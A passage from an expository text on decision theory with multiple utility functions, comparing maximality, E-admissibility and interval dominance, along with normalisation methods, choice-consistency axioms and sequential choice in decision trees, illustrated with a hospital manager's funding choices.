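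These restricted weights also affect maximality, shrinking its permitted set from {1, 2, 3, 5} to {2}. The choice of zero points still doesn't affect either rule, as adding 10 to u₂ showed earlier.

| Rule | Utility set | Common units? | Common zero points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, E-admissibility | A list of utilities, or all their mixes | No | No |
| Maximality, E-admissibility | Mixes with restricted weights | Yes | No |
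| Interval dominance | Any with several utilities | Yes | Yes |

Stating the restriction as a trade-off avoids the trouble with restricted weights. Weights from 0.28 to 0.70 mean that one unit of u₁ is worth between 0.39 and 2.33 of the original units of u₂. If u₂ is multiplied by ten, the same judgement becomes 3.9 to 23.3 units, and the weights change to match. The student who compared careers made statements of this kind, so her preferences fixed the exchange rates without mentioning weights.

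### Partial comparability

Economists faced this problem when they tried to add up the welfare of different people. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had considered only the two extremes, full comparability and none. Most people's judgements fall in between. Someone may be sure that the other Romans lost more welfare from the burning of Rome than Nero gained, yet have no exact rate for converting his welfare into theirs.

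Sen modelled such judgements with a set of possible lists of weights on people's welfare. One outcome is better than another if its weighted total is higher for every list in the set. If the set contains all possible lists, an outcome is better only when it is better for everyone, and if it contains a single list, the ranking is complete.

A utility set with restricted weights has partial comparability in this sense, applied to one agent's utilities instead of different people's welfare. The weights can be used to compare gains and losses, but not levels, such as whether Nero was better off than a given Roman. They therefore provide the units that E-admissibility needs but not the zero points that interval dominance needs.

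### Two anchor outcomes

The simplest way to fix both is to choose two outcomes, t and b, such that every utility in U ranks t above b, and to give them the values 1 and 0 under each utility:

vⱼ(x) = (uⱼ(x) − uⱼ(b)) / (uⱼ(t) − uⱼ(b)).

Seidenfeld and colleagues scale all their utilities this way. They assume one anchor is the best prize and the other is the worst, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. Any mix of the scaled utilities also gives the anchors 1 and 0, so it needs no further scaling. The scale also stays the same when the menu changes.

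However, the choice of anchors can decide the outcome. Suppose the hospital as it stands is worth (0, 0) and serves as b. One analyst uses a better-equipped screening programme, f⁺ = (1.1, 0.1), as t. Another uses a better-equipped ward worth (0.1, 1.1). Both are better than b under every utility. On the first scale, the screening programme is worth (0.91, 0), the ward (0, 10) and the clinic (0.36, 4). If w lies between 0.25 and 0.75, only the ward is E-admissible on the first scale, and only the screening programme is E-admissible on the second.

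On the first analyst's scale, a tiny improvement in quality counts as much as a large increase in patient numbers, and nothing in the manager's preferences supports that. Anchors that are far apart under every utility would be safer. The best and worst outcomes are the obvious candidates, but Jansen and colleagues point out that they may not exist. The outcome with the highest value under one utility may be incomparable to all the others.

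### Range normalisation

Range normalisation instead lets each utility have its own best and worst options within some reference set:

rⱼ(x) = (uⱼ(x) − minⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ).

Economists call this the zero-one rule. Jansen and colleagues use it for their interval criteria but leave the utilities unnormalised for criteria that compare options under one utility at a time, which agrees with the table above.

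A second restriction for the interval criteria excludes utilities under which a strict preference amounts to a difference smaller than some threshold δ. Raising δ narrows each option's interval, so an analyst can raise it until the criterion separates two options, then ask the decision maker whether she is willing to ignore differences smaller than that value.

A mix of range-normalised utilities may not be range-normalised itself. The manager's equal mix of u₁ and u₂ gives the three programmes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If we also normalise every mix, these values become 1, 1 and 0, so the clinic's lowest value falls from 0.4 to 0.

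A more serious objection comes from work on moral uncertainty, where an agent weights each moral theory by their credence in it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family.

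On the absolutist theory, almost every option is either permissible or forbidden, so the difference between lying and telling the truth spans the theory's whole range. If Sophie's family has four members and each life counts as one unit, saving them covers only one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. Under this rule, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%. The rule depends only on the two ends of each scale, so it gives a lot of influence to any utility that puts most options near one end or the other.

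### Variance normalisation

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the spread of each utility over the whole reference set:

sⱼ(x) = (uⱼ(x) − meanⱼ) / sdⱼ,

where sdⱼ is the standard deviation of uⱼ's values. Their aim is to give every theory with the same credence an "equal say", and they make this precise in two ways.

The first way is geometric. With n options, a utility is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for its value on each option. Utilities that value all options equally have no influence on a decision, and they form a line. A utility's distance from this line measures its influence and is proportional to the standard deviation of its values. With two options, for example, the utility (−4, 1) has a standard deviation of 2.5 and (3, 4) has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first has five times as much influence until we normalise them.

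This argument relies on Euclidean distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, the same reasoning supports range normalisation.

The second argument borrows from the theory of voting power. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about how its credence will be divided among theories raises its credence in one of them by a tiny amount. The expected improvement in its decision, by that theory's own standard, should be the same whichever theory it is. Given some assumptions about the agent's ignorance, only variance normalisation achieves this. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports normalising by the average absolute difference between two options.

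Two rival rules do worse. Sen argued against the zero-one rule that it would be just as fair to set the worst option to 0 and the sum of all the values to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should not make the gap between the mean and the maximum the same for every utility function. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that both rules treat a utility function differently from its negative.

It is less clear that the manager's utilities should have equal influence. If they belonged to two members of the hospital board, equal influence would be a reasonable principle of fairness. But if they describe her own unsettled values, patient numbers might matter more to her than quality. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues record a similar objection, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. For interval dominance, variance normalisation also needs a convention for where to put each utility's zero.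 The formula above puts it at the mean. This choice affects which intervals overlap, but not how weighted sums rank the options.

Variance also depends on how often an option appears in the reference set. *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* makes this objection, which the manager's menu illustrates. With f, g and h on the menu, both utilities have a standard deviation of 0.411, and an equal weighting leaves f and g tied. Adding a second screening programme that is exactly as good as f raises the standard deviation of u₁ to 0.424 and lowers that of u₂ to 0.409. This gives u₂ more influence and breaks the tie in favour of the ward. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* therefore includes indifference to cloned options among its tests for normalisation methods.

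### Normalising on the current menu

Range and variance normalisation both need a reference set, and the options on the menu are the easiest to use. The cost appears when the menu changes. Suppose it contains

p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1), y = (0.9, 0.8), x = (0.3, 0.6).

Both utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation changes nothing. Interval dominance rejects x because x's highest value is 0.6 and y's lowest is 0.8. Adding z = (0.5, −9) makes the values under u₂ run from −9 to 1, so range normalisation adds 9 to each and divides by 10.

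| Option | Original values | Interval without z | Values after adding z | Interval with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | 0 to 1 | (1, 0.9) | 0.9 to 1 |
| q | (0, 1) | 0 to 1 | (0, 1) | 0 to 1 |
| y | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.8 to 0.9 | (0.9, 0.98) | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| x | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.3 to 0.6 | (0.3, 0.96) | 0.3 to 0.96 |
| z | (0.5, −9) | – | (0.5, 0) | 0 to 0.5 |

The highest minimum is now 0.9. Interval dominance rules out z, which reaches only 0.5, but it permits x again because x reaches 0.96, even though x is still worse than y under both utilities. Adding z widened the range of u₂, so the other four options now lie close together at the top of its scale.

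Variance normalisation still happens to exclude x in this example, but adding z shrinks the gap between y's lowest value and x's highest from 0.53 to 0.05 standard deviations.

The same stretching affects E-admissibility when the weights are restricted. If w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, only y is E-admissible before z is added. Adding z in effect reduces the influence of u₂ to a tenth, so p is now better than y whenever w is above 0.444 and becomes E-admissible too.

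Normalising on the menu can also produce cycles when the weights are fixed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories that have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Option | Theory R (0.4) | Theory S (0.3) | Theory T (0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

On a menu of two, every theory's preferred option gets the same lead, however small the original difference, so the agent chooses the option preferred by the theories with more total credence. B therefore beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. If the agent instead uses the numbers in the table as a fixed scale, the cycle disappears and C is best.

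Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, gives a case in which an agent's choices are worse than an available alternative under every theory it considers. The agent has equal credence in two theories and expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. If the news favours the first theory, the agent will choose between (5, 1) and (4, 4), where the numbers are the values under the first and second theories. If it favours the second, the choice will be between (1, 5) and (4, 4). After normalisation, the agent always chooses the option that is better under the theory with more credence, so it takes (5, 1) in one case and (1, 5) in the other. If the first theory is true, the news favours it with probability 0.6, so the expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the same holds for the second theory. Taking (4, 4) in both cases would have been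 worth 4 under either theory.

### Choosing a wider reference set

The reference set could include more than the menu. Normalising over all possible options fails for any utility function without a highest or lowest value, such as one that counts total happiness. Normalising over all options available at the start avoids Gustafsson's case, but then the choice between two options depends on options the agent can no longer choose.

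Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose averaging the variance over all the menus the agent might face, weighted by its original prior probabilities. This allows some decisions to have higher stakes under one utility than under another. Whether to lie, for instance, can matter a lot to a Kantian and little to a utilitarian. They admit that an agent will often have little idea where an option falls in such a large distribution, but they intend their method as a standard of correctness, not a procedure to follow. Gustafsson replies that what the agent should do now shouldn't depend on the priors it once had.

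No method avoids all such problems. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that if a normalisation never selects an option that is worse than another on every utility, and the choice doesn't depend on one utility alone, then irrelevant alternatives can affect what it selects. With any such method, board members who reported their own utilities could also gain by misreporting them. The result about irrelevant alternatives applies to fixed anchors too, because the values of t and b affect every choice even when neither is on the menu. But their influence is the same on every menu, so adding z would not bring x back.

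### When the menu keeps changing

New abilities give an AI system new options, some of which may be terrible by one of its utilities. If the system normalises on its current menu, each such option weakens that utility's influence on the choice among the others. If z were worth −999 under u₂ instead of −9, the difference between y and x under u₂ would fall from 0.2 to 0.0002. A system that became able to do great harm by one standard would therefore give almost no weight to ordinary differences by that standard, even if it never chose the harmful option. Anyone who can add options to the menu could exploit this. For example, a department that wanted x funded could propose z, knowing that the board would reject it.

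Designers who use interval dominance or restricted weights should therefore fix the scale before the menu grows, preferably with anchors that are far apart under every utility. However, a fixed scale takes an exchange rate that people judged on familiar outcomes and applies it to outcomes far outside that range. The designers might reject the rate if they considered those outcomes directly, and if they then change the anchors, some verdicts on the old options may change too. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid both problems if U is a fixed list of utilities or all of their mixes, but then the designers can't rule out even the most extreme weights.

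## Consistency when the menu changes

Under range normalisation, adding the disastrous option z to a menu made x acceptable again after interval dominance had rejected it. Condition alpha in choice theory forbids this, and several other conditions describe how a rule's choices from different menus should relate. Even on a fixed scale, the three rules don't all satisfy the same conditions.

### Six conditions

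Let C be a choice function, and let A and B be menus.

- Alpha (contraction): if x is in C(B), and A is a smaller menu that still contains x, then x is in C(A). Equivalently, a rejected option stays rejected when the menu gains options.
- Gamma (expansion): if x is in both C(A) and C(B), then x is in C(A ∪ B).
- Beta: if x and y are both in C(A), and B contains all of A, then C(B) contains either both or neither.
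- Aizerman's condition: if C(B) ⊆ A ⊆ B, then C(A) ⊆ C(B). Deleting some rejected options does not bring back another.
- Independence: C(pA + (1 − p)z) = pC(A) + (1 − p)z for every p above 0 and up to 1. The menu pA + (1 − p)z offers, for each x in A, a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise.
- Mixture axiom: if x is in C(A), then x is in C(H(A)), where H(A) contains every lottery over the options in A.

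Bradley illustrates alpha with a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak after hearing that the fish has run out. The diner had not chosen the fish, so its absence should make no difference.

The table assumes finite menus, fixed scales and a utility set whose members disagree.

| Condition | Maximality | E-admissibility | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
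| Alpha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gamma | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beta | No | No | No |
| Aizerman's condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixture axiom | No | Yes | No |

### Alpha, Aizerman's condition and splitting a menu

Maximality and interval dominance satisfy alpha because an option that rules out another still does so when more options are added to the menu. E-admissibility satisfies it because a utility function that ranks x first on a menu also ranks x first on any subset of that menu containing x.

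Aizerman's condition requires that deleting rejected options from a menu never makes another rejected option permissible. To see that E-admissibility satisfies it, suppose the rule permits x from A, and A contains everything it permits from a larger menu B. Then x ranks first in A under some utility function u in the set. Some option b ranks first in B under u, so the rule permits b from B, and b is therefore in A. Since u(x) is at least u(b), x also ranks first in B. Maximality and interval dominance satisfy the condition because every option they reject from B is beaten by one they permit, which is still in A. A rule can fail the condition if its "better than" relation is not transitive. If z beats y and y beats x but z doesn't beat x, the rule permits only z from {x, y, z}, but it also permits x once y is deleted.

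According to *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), Aizerman and Malishevski showed in 1981 that alpha and Aizerman's condition are together equivalent to path independence:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

To see why the two conditions imply it, let S be C(A) ∪ C(B). By alpha, every option that the rule permits from A ∪ B is in S, and the rule also permits it from S, so C(A ∪ B) ⊆ C(S). Since C(A ∪ B) ⊆ S ⊆ A ∪ B, Aizerman's condition gives C(S) ⊆ C(A ∪ B).

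With a path-independent rule, the hospital manager can let two departments narrow down their own proposals and then choose among those that remain. This works only if each department forwards every proposal the rule permits. Suppose one department considers the screening programme f and the clinic h, finds both E-admissible, and forwards only the clinic. When the manager then compares the clinic with the ward g, the clinic is E-admissible, but it would not have been if she had compared all three programmes.

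### Gamma and pairwise reasons

E-admissibility fails gamma because it permits the clinic against screening alone and against the ward alone but rejects it when both are available. The pairwise rules satisfy gamma because they reject an option from A ∪ B only when a single rival rules it out. That rival is in A or in B, so the rule also rejects the option from that menu.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) cites Sen's 1971 theorem that a choice rule satisfies both alpha and gamma exactly when it chooses the maximal elements of some preference relation. To show that alpha and gamma guarantee such a relation, say that y beats x when C({x, y}) = {y}. If x is in C(A), alpha implies that the rule permits x from every pair {x, y} with y in A, so nothing in A beats x. Conversely, if nothing in A beats x, the rule permits x from each of those pairs, and repeated use of gamma shows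 that it permits x from A. Because E-admissibility violates gamma, no preference relation between options can reproduce it.

Bradley accepts gamma and rejects both beta and the mixture axiom, so by his standards this test favours maximality. A defender of E-admissibility can reply that the manager may choose the clinic over each rival only under certain weightings. She may choose it over screening if quality has a weight of at least 0.6, and over the ward if patient numbers have a weight of at least 0.6. No single weighting meets both conditions, yet gamma still permits the clinic when all three options are available. This reply works only if the manager's choice has to reflect one weighting. Gamma is reasonable if she just needs a justification for choosing the clinic over each rival separately.

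### Beta, mixtures and independence

A rule satisfies both alpha and beta exactly when it picks the top of a complete ranking, possibly with ties. Incomplete values therefore rule out beta. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both f and g from {f, g}, but when the better-equipped screening programme f⁺ is added, they reject f and still permit g. Interval dominance still permits f in that case, but it violates beta on another menu. It permits all of {f, g, h}, but when a coin toss between f and g, worth 0.5 under both utilities, is added, it rejects only h, the clinic.

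Bradley doesn't count this as a flaw, since beta makes sense only for an agent that judges options on a single scale. He borrows an example from Robert Sugden in which a fast car beats a more manoeuvrable one head to head but loses to it when other cars are on the track. However, this example violates alpha, since the manoeuvrable car wins on the large menu but loses on the small one. Beta holds trivially, because only one car wins the small race. The manager's three screening and ward options illustrate Bradley's point better.

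As we saw, maximality fails the mixture axiom. Interval dominance fails it in the same way, since it also permits the clinic until the coin toss is added to the menu. E-admissibility satisfies the axiom. A witness that ranks x first among the basic options also ranks it at least as high as any lottery over them, because a lottery's value is an average of the basic options' values. In *Modelling Indifference with Choice Functions*, Van Camp, de Cooman and colleagues wanted a list of axioms that maximality could satisfy, so they adopted a weaker requirement. If every option on a menu lies on the line between two of them, the rule must permit at least one of those two.

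Interval dominance is the only one of the three rules that violates independence. It permits f when f⁺ is also available. But if each is combined with the ward in an even lottery, the results are worth (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.55), and interval dominance rejects the first.

### Complete rankings behind an incomplete one

Aizerman and Malishevski also showed that, with finitely many options, a rule satisfies both alpha and Aizerman's condition exactly when it can be represented by a list of complete rankings. Under this representation, the rule permits x from a menu if and only if some ranking on the list puts x first among the options in that menu. Hervé Moulin called this pseudo-rationalisation, because the rule behaves like a group of rational agents with different rankings.

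The argument for E-admissibility above also shows that any such list satisfies both conditions. For the other direction, suppose the rule permits x from A. We build a ranking from the top down:

1. Let R be the set of options not yet ranked, which at first is all of them. If the rule permits any option from R that is not in A, rank it next. Repeat until C(R) lies inside A.
2. All of A is still in R, so C(R) ⊆ A ⊆ R. By Aizerman's condition, the rule permits x from R. Rank x next.
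3. Keep adding an option that the rule permits from those that remain, until none are left.

This ranking puts x first in A. On any other menu, the rule permits the ranking's top option from a larger set containing that menu, so by alpha it permits that option from the menu too. Making one such ranking for each menu and each option the rule permits from it gives the list.

All three rules therefore have the form of E-admissibility, with rankings in place of utilities, but use different rankings. Maximality uses every complete ranking that agrees with dominance. If no option in A dominates x, we can rank all the options that dominate x at the top, then x, then everything else, ordering each group so that it respects dominance. The whole ranking agrees with dominance, because any option in the bottom group that dominated one in the top group would also dominate x. The options above x are all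 outside A, so x comes first in A. Conversely, if some y in A dominates x, every ranking that agrees with dominance puts y above x.

Some of these rankings are hard to defend. Van Camp and colleagues give an example in which maximality permits an option that no complete ranking satisfying independence puts first, and the clinic is another. Suppose a complete ranking of lotteries puts h above both f and g. By independence, h is better than an even lottery between h and f, and that lottery is better than a coin toss between g and f. So h ranks above the coin toss, even though the coin toss dominates h. This strengthens Levi's complaint that no weighting of u₁ and u₂ puts the clinic first, because it does not assume that the manager must resolve her conflict by weighting the two utilities. The argument does not apply if one thinks the manager's conflict needs no resolution.

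### Axioms that single out a rule

Seidenfeld and colleagues give axioms for coherent choice, their version of E-admissibility for any set of probability-utility pairs. They write A ≺ B when the rule permits choosing no option in A from the combined menu A ∪ B. Their axioms come in four groups.

- Alpha and a version of Aizerman's condition, which together make ≺ a strict partial order on menus. Alpha excludes interval dominance with scales that depend on the menu.
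- Independence, which excludes Γ-maximin and interval dominance, and the mixture axiom, which excludes maximality.
- Continuity. If menus Bₙ and Aₙ converge to B and A, Bₙ ≺ Aₙ for every n, and A ≺ N, then B ≺ N. A companion axiom covers the case N ≺ B. Together they exclude strict priorities.
- Dominance. Replacing an option with one that is at least as good in every state must not rescue another option that the rule had rejected. This excludes rules under which improving a rival makes it less of a threat.

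Continuity is the least transparent of these axioms. A manager might value options by patient numbers and quality, in that order, and consider quality only to break ties. She prefers a screening programme worth (1/n, 0) to a large ward worth (0, 1), however large n is. As n grows, the programme's worth approaches (0, 0), so continuity requires her to find (0, 0) at least as good as the large ward. But she prefers a small ward worth (0, 0.5) to (0, 0), so she would also have to prefer the small ward to the large one. That is absurd, so her priorities violate continuity.

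Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that every set of probability-utility pairs satisfies the axioms. To prove a converse, they need more than a witness for each permitted option on each menu, which is fairly easy to find. The witnesses must also belong to a single set that permits the right options on every menu. The converse they prove is slightly weaker because, as in their 1995 theorem, the utilities may be only almost independent of the state when there are at least three prizes. For any ε > 0, the set then includes a pair whose utilities for the prizes vary by at most ε across states with a total probability of at least 1 − ε.

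De Bock characterises maximality and E-admissibility within one framework. The options are gambles, which have a numerical value in each state, and rejecting x means that some other option on the menu is better, though the agent may not know which. A choice function is Archimedean if it meets three requirements:

- Adding the same gamble to every option changes nothing.
- The agent's rejections fit together coherently, which includes satisfying alpha.
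- A continuity condition holds, based on the idea that if y is better than x, then y is still better after paying some small enough price.

The continuity condition allows an agent to be sure that a coin is biased without knowing which way, although her credal set then has a gap at exactly one half.

De Bock proves that a choice function is Archimedean exactly when it corresponds to a set of lower previsions. A lower prevision gives each gamble its lowest expected value over a set of distributions, called a credal set. In effect, the agent has a collection of credal sets, and the rule permits x if x is maximal according to at least one of them. The rule is E-admissibility if every credal set in the collection has a single member, and maximality if the collection consists of one closed credal set.

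Among Archimedean choice functions, the E-admissible ones are exactly those that satisfy a version of the mixture axiom. The maximal ones are exactly those that are binary, meaning that they permit x from a menu exactly when they permit it against each other option taken alone. By Sen's argument, a choice function is binary exactly when it satisfies alpha and gamma. The choice between the two rules is therefore a choice between gamma and the mixture axiom. De Bock shows that an Archimedean choice function that satisfies both maximises expected utility under a single distribution.

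The tolerance rule of Jansen and colleagues also fits this framework. Its collection contains every set of distributions that lie within the tolerance of one another. Although the rule is a compromise between two others, it can fail both conditions. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the weight, it permits the clinic worth 0.4 against either rival alone but not against both, which violates gamma. It also permits the clinic worth 0.49, but not once the coin toss is available, which violates the mixture axiom.

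These theorems carry over to values if we replace the states with basic utilities u₁, …, uₘ on fixed scales and the probabilities with weights. The menus in the proofs then need options with every combination of values under those utilities, but a real hospital will not have all of these options. This matters less if we treat the axioms as constraints on how the manager would choose if those options were available.

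### What choices reveal about the set

Van Camp and colleagues describe a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Under the dominance rule, a person who knows this has the same strict pairwise preferences between bets as someone who knows nothing about the coin. Under E-admissibility, their choices from a larger menu can differ. Suppose both are offered 1 for heads, 1 for tails or a certain 0.5. The person who knows about the coin rejects the 0.5, because it is best under neither of her two distributions. The other person may take it, because it ties for best if heads has a probability of one half.

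The test of Seidenfeld and colleagues for whether U contains a particular mix, which we applied earlier to two utilities, works for any number. For the mix with weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the smallest weight is 0.2, so we offer a constant option worth 0.2 under all three utilities. For each utility we add an option that is worth 0.2 divided by its weight under that utility and nothing under the others:

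(0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0.5).

Under this mix, all four are worth 0.2. Any other mix gives at least one utility a higher weight, so the corresponding option is worth more than 0.2. E-admissibility therefore permits the constant option exactly when U contains this mix. In the counterexample of Schervish and colleagues, maximality gave the same result whether or not U contained it.

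Choices can reveal less under rules that use only each option's lowest and highest values. Suppose the manager's set contains every weight w above 0.4 and up to 0.75. Screening is worth w, which is more than the clinic's 0.4 under every mix in the set, so maximality rejects the clinic. But the lower limit of screening's value is 0.4. Γ-maximin therefore ranks the two equally, as Schervish and colleagues note for the original bets, and interval dominance permits the clinic.

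For an agent that chooses between lotteries, we can run such tests without a list of basic utilities or a common scale. Suppose we want to know whether the set of the student considering a career as a violinist, surgeon or clerk contains a utility that puts surgery exactly halfway between the other two. We offer her a certain career as a surgeon, an even chance of violinist or clerk, and a coin toss between those two options. If surgery is worth more than the halfway point, the certain career is best, and if it is worth less, the even chance is best. The coin toss ties for best only at the halfway point, so E-admissibility permits it exactly when her set contains that utility. Repeating this for other values maps out the whole set. With n outcomes, the menu needs n − 2 such pairs of lotteries around one central lottery, provided that all her utilities agree that one particular outcome is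 better than another.

Heller's *Justifiable choice* (2009) proves a representation theorem directly for utilities. An agent that satisfies its axiom has a unique convex set of utility functions and chooses an option exactly when it is best under one of them. The published version (Heller 2012) calls x "revealed inferior" to y if the agent never chooses x when y is on the menu or is a lottery over options on the menu. The axiom requires the agent to be willing to choose any option that is not revealed inferior to another option on the menu or to a lottery over the menu. This requirement makes the set convex. If U contains only u₁ and u₂, the manager violates it by rejecting the better clinic, worth (0.6, 0.6), from a menu with f and g, because the clinic is not revealed inferior to f, g or any lottery between them. Someone who doubts that U should contain averages of its members therefore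 has reason to doubt the axiom.

The transfer is harder when beliefs are also unsettled, because the usual axiom of state independence is too weak without completeness, as the example of red, blue and the weather showed. *The shape of incomplete preferences* discusses two remedies. The first is to use a stronger axiom. The second, which the paper attributes to Seidenfeld, is to add a missing preference whenever the opposite preference would contradict the axioms.

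### Inferring further choices from a record

An observer usually has only a short record of choices. Decadt and colleagues take a finite list of rejections and work out which further options an E-admissible agent must reject. They keep every distribution consistent with the record and apply E-admissibility to that set, so they reject only what the record requires.

Their example has three states, which we can again read as three basic utilities with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The record covers six options:

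c₁ = (−1, 2, −2), c₂ = (−2, 2, −1), c₃ = (0, 3, −11),
c₄ = (0, −7, −1), c₅ = (2, 5, −9), c₆ = (0, −2, −1).

The agent rejected c₂, c₃ and c₄ from a menu with c₁, so c₁ must be worth more than each of them. Since the weights add up to one, w₁ > w₃, w₃ > 0.1 and w₂ > 0.1. She also rejected c₁ from a menu with c₅ and c₆, so at least one of those two must be worth more than c₁, but the record does not show which. If c₅ is worth more, then w₃ < 0.3. If c₆ is worth more, then w₂ < 0.2.

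Now she faces a new menu with a = (1, −3, 1), b = (1, 1, −2) and o = (0, 0, 0). Option a is worth 1 − 4w₂ and option b is worth 1 − 3w₃, so o is best only if w₂ is at least 1/4 and w₃ is at least 1/3. Both alternatives exclude this, so she must reject o. She may choose a or b, since a is best at the weights (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) and b at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Maximality would permit o, because neither a nor b beats it at every remaining weighting. The "or" leaves a set of weightings that is not convex, and adding their averages would make o permissible, since o is best at, for instance, (0.37, 0.27, 0.36).

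In general, the method chooses one possible superior for each rejected option and uses a linear program to look for weights that satisfy the resulting inequalities and make the tested option best. It repeats this for every combination of superiors until it finds a solution. If no combination gives weights that fit the record, the agent's choices were not E-admissible. This can take a lot of computation, since twenty rejections with three possible superiors each can require about 3.5 billion programs for each option tested. A rejection from a menu of two adds no combinations, but it gives no evidence about whether the set contains averages.

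*Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020), by three of the same authors, uses weaker axioms. A choice rule satisfies them exactly when there is a set of strict partial orders such that the rule permits an option if it is undominated in at least one of the orders. An observer who doesn't know whether the agent follows maximality or E-admissibility can use this approach, but will usually infer less from the same record.

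The linear programs also work without basic utilities if the options are lotteries over a finite list of outcomes. The unknowns are then the utilities of the outcomes instead of the weights, and "this lottery is better than that one" is still a linear inequality. The student's two statements about careers were a record of this kind, and in each comparison only one option could be the better one.

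## Choosing whole plans and choosing step by step

A hospital manager who opens a small ward this year will have to decide next year whether to expand it. She can apply her choice rule once, to complete plans, or apply it separately at each decision. The two methods agree if she has a single utility function and every chance event has a positive probability, but they can disagree if she has several utility functions. A series of choices that the rule permits can then leave her worse off, under every utility function in the set, than another available plan would have.

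### Decision trees and plans

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem with several stages, drawn from left to right. The agent chooses a branch at each decision node, an event determines the branch at each chance node, and the outcomes are at the right-hand ends. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, use the example of a walker deciding whether to take a waterproof on tomorrow's walk. With it, the walk is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Without it, the walk is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. She can also buy a newspaper first, at a cost of c, for the weather forecast.

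A plan specifies what to do at every decision node the agent might reach. "Buy the newspaper, and take the waterproof only if it forecasts rain" is one of the walker's six plans. In the normal form method, the agent lists all the plans, works out what each is worth, and applies the choice rule to the list as if it were a menu. An extensive form solution instead marks the permitted branches at each decision node, and the agent picks one on reaching that node.

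Large trees have too many plans to list. A tree in which every path passes at least 20 decision nodes has over a million. Backward induction avoids the list by starting at the right-hand end and keeping the best option at each decision node. Suppose the newspaper forecasts rain with probability 0.6, and rain follows with probability 0.7 after that forecast and 0.2 after a forecast of dry weather. After a forecast of rain, the walk is worth 11.5 with the waterproof and 9.5 without. After a dry forecast, it is worth 14 with the waterproof and 17 without. The newspaper plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7, minus its cost c. Without the newspaper, both options are worth 12.5, so she should buy it if it costs less than 1.2.

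With several utility functions, each outcome has one value per function, and a chance node averages the values for each function separately. A plan for the hospital manager therefore has a pair of values, just like an option on a menu.

### Permitted steps that add up to a dominated plan

Suppose the manager funds one project this year and another next year. Each year the options are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), and the values from the two years are summed. Her utility set contains all mixes of u₁ and u₂, with weight w on u₁. The options are worth 3w, 3(1 − w) and 2, so (3, 0) is best when w is at least 2/3, (0, 3) when w is at most 1/3, and (2, 2) in between. E-admissibility permits all three, and so do maximality and interval dominance, which never reject an E-admissible option.

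| | (3, 0) next year | (0, 3) next year | (2, 2) next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) this year | (6, 0) | (3, 3) | (5, 2) |
| (0, 3) this year | (3, 3) | (0, 6) | (2, 5) |
| (2, 2) this year | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | (4, 4) |

If she takes (3, 0) and then (0, 3), she ends up with (3, 3), although she could have had (4, 4). Each choice is optimal under some weight, but one requires a weight of at least 2/3 and the other a weight of at most 1/3, so no single utility function supports both. If she applies the rules to the nine whole plans instead, all three reject the two plans worth (3, 3) and permit the other seven.

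The loss grows with the number of steps. Over ten years of alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3), she would collect (15, 15) instead of (20, 20). Picking at random among the three options each year would give her an average of 1.67 a year under each utility instead of 2. She loses without anyone exploiting her, unlike in a money pump, where a series of trades leaves the agent worse off.

Remembering what she has received does not solve the problem. After she takes (3, 0), the totals still open to her are (6, 0), (3, 3) and (5, 2), and none dominates another. To rule out (0, 3) in the second year, she has to compare (3, 3) with (4, 4), which she can no longer get.

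A chance node makes the difficulty worse. Suppose she chooses only once, from the same three options, after a coin lands heads or tails. The plan "(3, 0) if heads, (0, 3) if tails" is worth (1.5, 1.5), which is less than she would get by taking (2, 2) either way. But she can't avoid this plan by ruling out an option at either node, because each option at each node belongs to some permitted plan. To avoid it when the coin lands tails, she has to know what she would have done after heads.

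Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, give an example with the same structure. E-admissibility permits two of the four plans, but when applied at each node it permits every branch. A list of permitted branches cannot represent such a set of plans.

### Backward induction over sets of plans

Ordinary backward induction replaces each part of the tree with a single number, which is impossible when the agent's values leave several options unranked. Kikuti and colleagues proposed keeping a set of plans instead. At the last decision nodes, the agent applies its rule and discards the options it rejects. At each earlier node, it combines the remaining options into every possible plan and applies the rule again, working back to the start of the tree. Huntley and Troffaes use almost the same method, but they also apply the rule at chance nodes.

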